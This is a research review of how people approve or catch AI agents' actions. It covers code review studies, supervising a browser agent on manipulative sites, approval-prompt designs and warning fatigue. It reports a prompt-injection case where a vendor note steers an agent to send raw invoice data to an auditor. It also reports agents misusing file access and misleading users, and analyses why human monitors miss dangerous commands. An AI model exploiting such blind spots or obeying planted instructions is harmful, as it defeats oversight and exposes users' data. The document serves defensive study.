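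One of the tasks shows why generic checks fail. The function was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the code returns something else. To think of that test, the participant has to consider what could be wrong with this particular function.

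Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix the defect, and seeing their results between rounds changed their ratings little. Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work on different defects. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who generally gave low ones, which is a further problem for surveys that ask developers whether they read requests carefully.

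Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the successful tasks, which fits with reading and thinking.

The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch that recorded heart and breathing data, but neither gaze nor the smartwatch data distinguished good reviews from bad ones. Across the whole group, people's eyes moved around less on the tasks where they fixed the defect. But among the 16 who fixed one defect and missed the other, most of that difference disappeared, and one measure reversed. These results offer little support for a product that tries to detect careless approval from gaze or heart rate.

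The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Some of this increase may be due to learning, but participants had also seen from the first-round results that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, which one said made them suspect a trap. The first-round figure is therefore probably the better guide to people who have no reason to be suspicious. Even that may be too high for everyday work, since four of the six functions contained a defect of some kind.

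A visible failure seems to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers would check an agent that occasionally fails in obvious ways more carefully than one that usually works, but only for the next item or so after each failure.

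### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A reviewer can also watch an agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 16 websites they built, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a ticked box that consents to data sharing and an extra item that appears in the shopping basket. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, on the other eight.

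The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator and could pause it. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. They could not take over from the agent or correct individual steps.

Participants avoided the manipulation more often in supervised runs, with average avoidance across all 16 tasks rising from 72% to 85%. Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for it in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count includes four designs that every participant avoided under both conditions. Supervision improved the result for ten designs and worsened it for two. Only about ten or twelve people saw each design in each condition, so one person's choice changes the rate for that design and condition by 8 to 10 percentage points.

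Operator itself accounts for much of this result. In an earlier phase without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the designs on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so a supervisor's judgement mattered most for those five.

| Websites | Average avoidance, person alone | Average avoidance, person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 designs that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
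| 5 designs on which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

The five hard designs included the ticked consent box, a confusingly worded question and terms that hid important information. Supervisors did better on these than people working alone, but still let the manipulation through nearly half the time. But on the site that misled users into thinking they had to register an account, supervisors avoided the manipulation in 25% of cases, compared with 40% for people working alone.

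Supervisors did better partly because they often stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This let them escape manipulations they had not noticed. The precaution is reasonable, but it also stops legitimate work. Every site in the study contained a manipulation, so there is no way to calculate how often the same people would have stopped an agent on a site without one.

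Participants also reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. When supervising, several looked only at the product that Operator had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Awareness was even lower in a larger study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an AI agent was misleading them.

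The screen made reviewing more work. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and missed steps. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and they were not examining the website while they did so.

### Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Every day, airport X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. If the security officer (the screener) spots a fake threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a projection. Many countries require airports to use this practice.

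Threat image projection systems record each baggage screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats the screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to 90%.

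These rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because some of the projected images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the mix of images in their sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images of loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of the images of a bag. Hit rates are better suited to comparing screeners with one another, since screeners with high rates also do better in certification tests.

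Even so, 88% is far higher than 13.6%. Screeners train for the task, search for threats as their main job, know that the machine plants some, and face retraining if they miss too many. Anthropic's testers worked under none of these conditions, and permission prompts interrupted whatever else they were doing. The comparison cannot show which difference matters most, but it does show that people can catch most planted threats when they examine items one at a time and nearly all are harmless.

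Planting test threats may improve performance as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. Performance data for the system are classified, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which settings work best.

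Becker and colleagues tested the effect on students who searched for a rare letter among similar-looking ones. In an experiment with 81 of them, the researchers mixed 50 displays containing a planted letter into 150 ordinary ones. The hit rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Telling students where the planted letter had been was not essential, but the researchers recommend it, partly because a planted letter that nobody notices cannot change people's sense of how common the target is.

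The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted letter was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, which may explain the difference. Searching for letters is much simpler than judging a command, and improvement may carry over more between items in a meaningful category, such as weapons. But an employer that plants only file deletions should not assume that its developers will also get better at spotting a request for excessive access rights.

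Choosing how often to plant false requests is another obstacle. In the experiment with 81 students, a quarter of the displays were plants. At that rate, a developer who answers 40 prompts a day would see ten false ones, and each refusal would interrupt real work until the software revealed the test and restored the original request. At one plant per 100 prompts, the same developer would take 50 working days to see 20. If they caught 16, their catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. An employer that plants so few requests can measure a team within weeks but would need many months to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

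## Why attention falls with repetition and rarity

A reviewer may approve a dangerous request without reading it, or may read it without understanding what the action would do. A reviewer may also understand the request but expect it to be safe because such requests nearly always are, or may defer to the system that proposed it. A log records the same click in all four cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

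| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Not read | The review is too short for reading, or the decision stays the same whatever the request says |
| Read but not understood | The reviewer can repeat the request but not say what it would do, and catches more when somebody explains it |
| Understood but expected to be safe | The reviewer can say what it would do, and catches more when danger is common or misses are costly |
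| Deferred to the system | The reviewer approves a request from the system but refuses the same request from another source |

The four explanations can also work together. Someone who expects a request to be safe has less reason to read it, and someone who trusts an agent has less reason to work out an unfamiliar command. Anthropic's trial with planted commands can't separate the four explanations, because its published results show only whether each tester refused.

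### Habituation to security warnings

When people first see a warning, the brain forms a model of it. If the next warning matches the model, the brain responds less, and people look less closely without deciding to. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed warnings. They found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling with later ones.

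Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how attention to warnings declined over five consecutive days. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. These included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, for example by turning red or jiggling, and each warning appeared four times. The researchers also mixed in new images of ordinary software to distinguish the effects of repetition from general tiredness.

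The average number of fixations (the pauses in which the eye takes in detail) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. A night without warnings restored about 0.4 of a fixation, too little to offset the decline. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports the same advantage over five days, but probably from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

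People don't see that many warnings in a normal day, and the people in the scanner did not have to decide whether to obey them. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 102 students' own phones. Every weekday for three weeks, each student chose, installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

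At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those who saw its appearance change refused 76%.

This is good evidence that repetition lowers the catch rate, because the experiment weakens two of the other explanations. The students knew which permissions to refuse, and risky requests were not rare, since more than a third of the warnings listed one. The warnings whose design stayed the same still listed different permissions each time, much as a coding agent shows a different command in the same box, so changing the text alone was not enough to hold the students' attention.

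But nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that ignoring the warnings was harmless. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the students who saw changing warnings either, yet those students kept refusing risky apps more often. The difference between the two groups accounts for 21 points of the 32-point fall. The other 11 could come from students learning that the warnings were harmless to ignore, boredom with the assignment, or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent.

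### Browser warnings that most people obeyed

People who have used the web for years still heed many browser warnings, so habituation cannot fully explain how they respond (Akhawe and Felt, 2013, *Alice in Warningland*). Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. The table gives the share of warnings that users bypassed. Users who bypassed a warning were not necessarily careless, because they may have had good reason to think it was wrong.

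| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be an imitation built to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but many certificate errors came from badly configured sites. Users bypassed certificate warnings more often, as they would if they had learned which warnings to believe.

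Chrome users bypassed certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and reliability can't explain the difference. Firefox's warning showed a policeman, used the word "untrusted" and took three clicks to bypass, while Chrome's took one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84% also made the third, and Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's malware warning but was bypassed at a higher rate.

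Part of the gap comes from what each browser counted. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate errors on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, and its rate left those errors out. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Also, once a user bypassed a warning, Firefox remembered the exception and did not warn about that site again, while Chrome warned on every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times would have a bypass rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The Firefox figure is also based on only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to users of a test version. Design probably explains some of the gap, but not all 37 points.

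The bypass rate for Chrome's malware warning varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%, even when its design stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt think the rate depended on which sites were listed as dangerous, because users may not believe a warning about a site they know.

The certificate data also allow a rough test of whether people read the warnings. Chrome named the specific error in the first paragraph, and bypass rates ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an untrusted issuer. This suggests that some users read that paragraph, though the two errors may occur on different kinds of site. Firefox named the error only in its last dialog, and the type of error made little difference to bypass rates at that point. Akhawe and Felt conclude that the dialog explained the errors badly. Alternatively, people who had already clicked twice to get past the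 warning may have made up their minds.

Technical knowledge did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. If confidence explains this difference, developers who supervise coding agents may make the same mistake.

### Volume and repetition in prescribing alerts

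When a doctor overrides a prescribing alert, they approve their own order despite the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The 2017 study itself covered 112 clinicians at primary care clinics in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. They overrode more than 99% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

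The researchers compared two explanations. One was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The other was overload, in which people receive so many alerts, many of them uninformative, that they cannot pick out the ones that matter. Because clinicians accepted hardly any drug alerts, the clearest results concern reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests.

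Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit, on average, were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Suppose that more reminders cause this drop and that it is the same for each one added. Relative to a visit with one reminder, the number accepted with *n* reminders is then

*n* × 0.7^(*n* − 1),

which gives 1.40 for two reminders, 1.47 for three and 1.37 for four. On these assumptions, a fourth reminder would reduce the total amount of recommended care that clinicians agree to. The 30% comes from comparing clinicians with one another, however, and they may differ in ways that the researchers did not measure.

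About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the proportion of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder concerned flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The finding seems to conflict with the phone experiment, but clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. They may have been used to the format long before the new reminders arrived, and the researchers acknowledge that heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. The researchers also cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell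 from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. According to the review, the study relied partly on self-reports and observed the nurses at only one point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

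Many overrides are correct because the clinician has information that the software lacks. For example, the patient may already have been taking the drug that triggers the alert, in which case a warning at each renewal adds nothing. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. This rate does not show whether they were repeating a mistake or a correct decision, which would probably have remained correct for most of the repeats.

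An alert can also be correct but badly timed. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) understood an alert but dismissed it, explaining that they open a patient's chart with a specific goal and an unrelated alert is not a priority at that moment.

A falling override rate can also mislead. After one hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Removing alerts that nearly everyone overrides lowers the rate even if nobody reads differently, so the drop doesn't show whether the pharmacists started reading more closely.

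### Rare targets

Dangerous requests are usually rare, and people miss rare things more often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists replications with letters, driving hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

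Signal detection theory separates two reasons people may miss rare targets. They may become worse at telling targets from everything else (lower sensitivity), or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists, did not differ reliably from novices.

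The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Telling people after every image whether they had been right increased the threshold shift by almost one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because the feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. A developer who approves hundreds of commands and sees no harm follow may be affected similarly, although real harm can take longer to appear than laboratory feedback.

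The planted letters in the previous section also came with feedback, but they made targets more common. Becker and colleagues found that the planted letters did not lower students' thresholds or make them inspect more of each display, so students probably improved because of where they looked first.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments in which people were no better at detecting rare targets when they searched in pairs or were forced to respond more slowly. Short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback did improve detection, but they also increased false alarms.

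Another explanation is that people get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else.

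People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. The model that best fitted accuracy on displays with a target included mind wandering but not how common the target was. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains most of the low-prevalence effect but probably not all of it.

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because Dewis and colleagues' models gave each participant a separate baseline for accuracy. Since each participant saw only one target frequency, those baselines could account for much of the difference between the two groups, and leaving out target frequency would then barely worsen the model's fit. When Dewis and colleagues included both factors, they found an effect of each. They also gave participants no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift is smaller without it. Mind wandering is a plausible cause of misses, but this experiment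 does not show that it matters more than the threshold.

A reviewer who misses a dangerous command has barely read it if falling attention matters more than the threshold for objecting. If the threshold matters more, the reviewer may have noticed something odd and decided it was not odd enough to object to.

### When a high threshold makes sense

A higher threshold is not always a mistake. Suppose that a reviewer notices some evidence in a request, such as a delete command that covers a whole folder. The likelihood ratio *L* is the probability of seeing that evidence in a dangerous request divided by the probability of seeing it in a safe one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should refuse when

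P(dangerous | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(safe | evidence) × cost of a false rejection.

By Bayes' rule, P(dangerous | evidence) / P(safe | evidence) equals *L* × P(dangerous) / P(safe). The reviewer should therefore refuse when *L* is greater than

β = (P(safe) / P(dangerous)) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss).

With 1 dangerous request in 1,000 and a miss 1,000 times as harmful as a false rejection, β is 999 × 1/1,000, or about 1. Rarity and severity cancel out, so the reviewer should refuse whenever the evidence points even slightly towards danger. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the harm from a miss, because an employer or customer bears the rest, β for the reviewer is 999 × 1/100, or about 10. Refusing is then in the reviewer's interest only if the evidence is at least ten times as likely in a dangerous request as in a safe one.

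The effect on the catch rate depends on how easily reviewers can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. Suppose the strength of the evidence is normally distributed for both kinds of request, with equal spread and means two standard deviations apart. The catch rate is then Φ(1 − ½ ln β) and the false rejection rate is Φ(−1 − ½ ln β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Cost of a miss to the reviewer (false rejection = 1) | β | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
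|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | about 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 999 | 0.7% | less than 0.001% |

All three reviewers read the same words and understand them equally well, yet the one who bears a tenth of the loss approves more than half of the dangerous requests. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove careless reading, and telling such a reviewer to read more carefully would not address the cause.

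People respond to payoffs in the direction the formula predicts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. But the formula describes the best decision rather than how people decide, and few reviewers know either the share of dangerous requests or how much harm a miss would cause.

### Automation bias and complacency

That calculation assumes the reviewer judges the evidence independently. In practice, an agent has already proposed the action, and the reviewer can treat the proposal itself as evidence that the action is right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews human-factors research on two related problems. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems reliable. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to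 miss problems because the system did not point them out (errors of omission).

Developers make an error of commission when they approve a harmful command because the agent proposed it, and an error of omission when they overlook one because the prompt carried no risk label. Labelling some requests as risky can therefore make the unlabelled ones look safer than they are.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either. Developers often do other work while an agent runs, which is when complacency arises.

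Deference is hard to distinguish from a reasonable expectation. A developer whose agent has been right 999 times in 1,000 can reasonably expect the next command to be safe, and the formula already includes that expectation in P(safe). A reviewer defers when they follow the system even though their own evidence outweighs its record. To test for deference, researchers would need to show people identical requests with the same stated record of accuracy, changing only whether the request appears to come from software or a colleague.

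In the eye-tracking study of code review by Khojah and colleagues, developers spent more time looking at code labelled as AI-written, though they didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Simple deference would predict that they spend less time on it. Complacency is a better explanation than deference for the supervisors on manipulative websites who looked only at Operator's choice, since people can't weigh evidence they never look at.

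### Herley's argument that ignoring warnings can be rational

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the computer security researcher Cormac Herley argued that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Following the advice takes every user time and effort, but only a few would have suffered the harm it prevents. Herley calculated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would cost about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses.

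The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. Suppose that a false rejection wastes one minute of work and a miss wastes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Suppose also that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that reviewers who read the requests detect danger as well as in the table above. They can either read each request or approve everything.

| Share of the loss that falls on the reviewer | Cost per 1,000 requests, approving all unread | Cost per 1,000 requests, reading and deciding at the best threshold | Reading time worth spending per request |
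|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 minutes | 317 minutes | 41 seconds |
| A tenth | 100 minutes | 72 minutes | 1.7 seconds |

The third column excludes reading time. The last column shows the saving per request, which is also the longest reading time that would be worthwhile. Spending 15 seconds on a 60-word request is worthwhile for a reviewer who bears the whole loss, but not for one who bears a tenth of it. An employer who bears the other nine tenths would want the reviewer to read every request, while the reviewer gains by approving them all unread.

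Irreversible actions weaken Herley's argument because the losses can be much larger. If a deletion destroys a month of work, or about 10,000 minutes, even a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss loses 1,000 minutes, and 41 seconds of reading is again worthwhile. Nobody can restore the only copy of a file the way a bank can refund a stolen payment. The average loss also understates the danger when a single loss could ruin a business, just as it understates the value of fire insurance.

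Large losses do not always justify reading, though. If only one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a loss of 10,000 minutes averages 6 seconds per request, which is less than the time it takes to read 60 words. And if the text does not show the danger, as with the command to delete old branches, reading it will not prevent the loss, however large.

The argument also depends on reviewers knowing roughly how common danger is, which is hard to learn from experience. Someone who answers 40 prompts a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous request in 25 working days. They could reasonably conclude that the prompts are pointless. When actions are reversible, a few small accidents would correct that belief with little harm, but when they are irreversible, the reviewer may discover the mistake only after a permanent loss.

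## What the request tells the reviewer

A reviewer can read every word of a request and still be unable to judge it, because the words may not show what the action will do. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody read the request. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports had both problems.

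These counts don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than an uninformative prompt, since nobody knows how many requests went through each. The 31 may also be too low, because a user who approved a destructive command may blame the agent and never mention the prompt. Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and 83 of the 290 describe a weakness without showing that it caused harm. A language model did most of the labelling, although the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand first and reviewed the model's output.

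In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, some or all of it was permanently lost.

### Commands that do not show what will run

One example in Zhong and colleagues' study is the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever program is in the file `setup.py`. Many Python projects have a file with that name, so the request looks routine. A reviewer reading four words a second can read the whole command in half a second, but will learn almost nothing about its effects because the prompt shows only the file's name. The program inside can do anything the user's account allows, including deleting the user's documents.

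The dangerous code may also come from outside the project. Zhong and colleagues describe how `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, could run a script from a malicious dependency (outside code that the project relies on). The script could copy the key that lets the user log in to other computers, while the prompt showed an ordinary build command.

A longer command can instead make a small change hard to recognize. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file, its approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. A reviewer had to know shell syntax to see how small the change was. The prompt also offered to always allow `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place.

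The same command can also be safe in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete the results of an earlier build and compile again. A file called the Makefile defines what "clean" does. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's entire history.

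A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell these two projects apart. They refuse it with the same probability *r* in both, so their catch rate and false rejection rate are both *r*. In the formula from the previous section, the command's text has a likelihood ratio of 1. A more suspicious reviewer refuses more often, but is no more likely to refuse in the dangerous project than in the other.

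Wu and colleagues tested this with automated reviewers. They built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless program behind it. With six existing protection systems, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the system. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changes, and restores the earlier state if a language model rejects the result. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

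Caper's reports contain facts that a command prompt lacks, though the study doesn't show how well people would do with the same information. One report showed that a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses. Caper had reduced a 165-kilobyte record to 3.4 kilobytes, but that is still roughly 500 words, or about two minutes of reading, so a person would need a shorter version.

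A trial run also can't reverse effects outside the isolated environment, so Caper disables the network inside it. The command to delete branches on a shared server, described at the start, would therefore appear only as an attempt to connect.

Developers who can't see a request's effects rely on clues such as whether it fits the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit. Checking for fit would catch an agent that asks to open private photos while fixing a web page, but it wouldn't help with `python3 setup.py` if the user had just asked the agent to install the project.

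### A permitted action that breaks the user's instructions

Sometimes even a complete and accurate description of the next action isn't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. The task then goes wrong in three steps:

1. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions.
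2. Following those instructions, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
3. The agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, the file name is unremarkable, and the request fits the task. Sending the file is forbidden only because of where its contents came from, and the approval prompt doesn't show that. The user can't take the rows back once the auditor has them.

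The researchers call this a cumulative failure. They contrast it with a local failure, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the request itself. An approval step for the copying might have exposed the problem earlier, but many products would not have required one. Zhong and colleagues report that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor all let an agent write files inside the project by default.

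### An experiment with four displays

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent, including some with cumulative failures. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, six on unsafe requests and six on legitimate ones, for a total of 960. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

| Display | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
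|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | A brief description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The above, plus details such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The above, plus the user's restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Linked summary | The same facts as the full log, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

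For the invoices, the linked summary included the user's restriction word for word. It also showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the earlier steps that proved this. It did not flag the conflict with the restriction, so the reviewer still had to notice it.

People who saw the short prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and haste is unlikely to be the main reason. An adult can read about 65 words in 16.3 seconds, and a brief description was probably shorter than that. Reviewers could not have found a cumulative failure in that description however long they looked at it.

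Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short prompt and the full log. The 95% range for that fall is roughly 10 to 35 points if the decisions are treated as independent, but it is probably somewhat wider because each person made 12 decisions.

The benefit of organising the facts better is much less certain. The rate of unsafe approvals was 8.3 points lower with the linked summary than with the full log, or 7.9 points lower after the researchers adjusted for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests. The 95% credible interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so there may be no effect. The linked summary also put its main statement directly above the decision buttons, which may have contributed to any benefit.

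The evidence on speed is a little stronger. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the linked summary than with the full log, and the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero. Both displays still took at least twice as long as the short prompt, and participants rated them as much more demanding. A developer who gets 40 prompts a day would spend 22 minutes on them with linked summaries, compared with 11 minutes with short prompts.

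The experiment can't show which of the added facts mattered most. The full log added the user's restriction and the history of the task at the same time, and the restriction alone may have accounted for much of the gain. Seeing the restriction might also help real users less, because they wrote it themselves and may remember it.

### Better judgement or more refusals

Participants with more information also refused more legitimate requests. The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the short prompt to 75.8% with the linked summary, while the false rejection rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Some of the extra catches could therefore come from greater suspicion rather than better judgement.

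The normal model from the previous section can roughly separate the two effects. On that model, the distance between safe and unsafe requests grew from about 1.3 standard deviations with the short prompt to about 1.8 with the linked summary. If participants with the linked summary had kept their false rejection rate at 8.3%, they would have caught about 65% of the unsafe requests. So about 20 of the 31 points came from telling the requests apart better, and the other 11 from refusing more readily.

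The extra refusals would matter more in ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the experiment's rates still apply. Reviewers with the linked summary would stop about three more dangerous requests than reviewers with the short prompt, but would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. Ignoring reading time, this tradeoff is worthwhile if approving a dangerous request does at least 19 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Mistakenly deleting the only copy of a database is easily that harmful, but mistakenly creating a draft email is not.

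The rates would probably be different outside the experiment, though, because half of the requests in it were unsafe, and people approve more bad requests when bad requests are rare. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, with only 20 for each display. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory.

Participants also missed many violations with the better displays. With the linked summary, they approved 7 of 40 requests where the action itself showed the violation. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as with the full log. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain and that a diagram might work better. These groups are small and overlap, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

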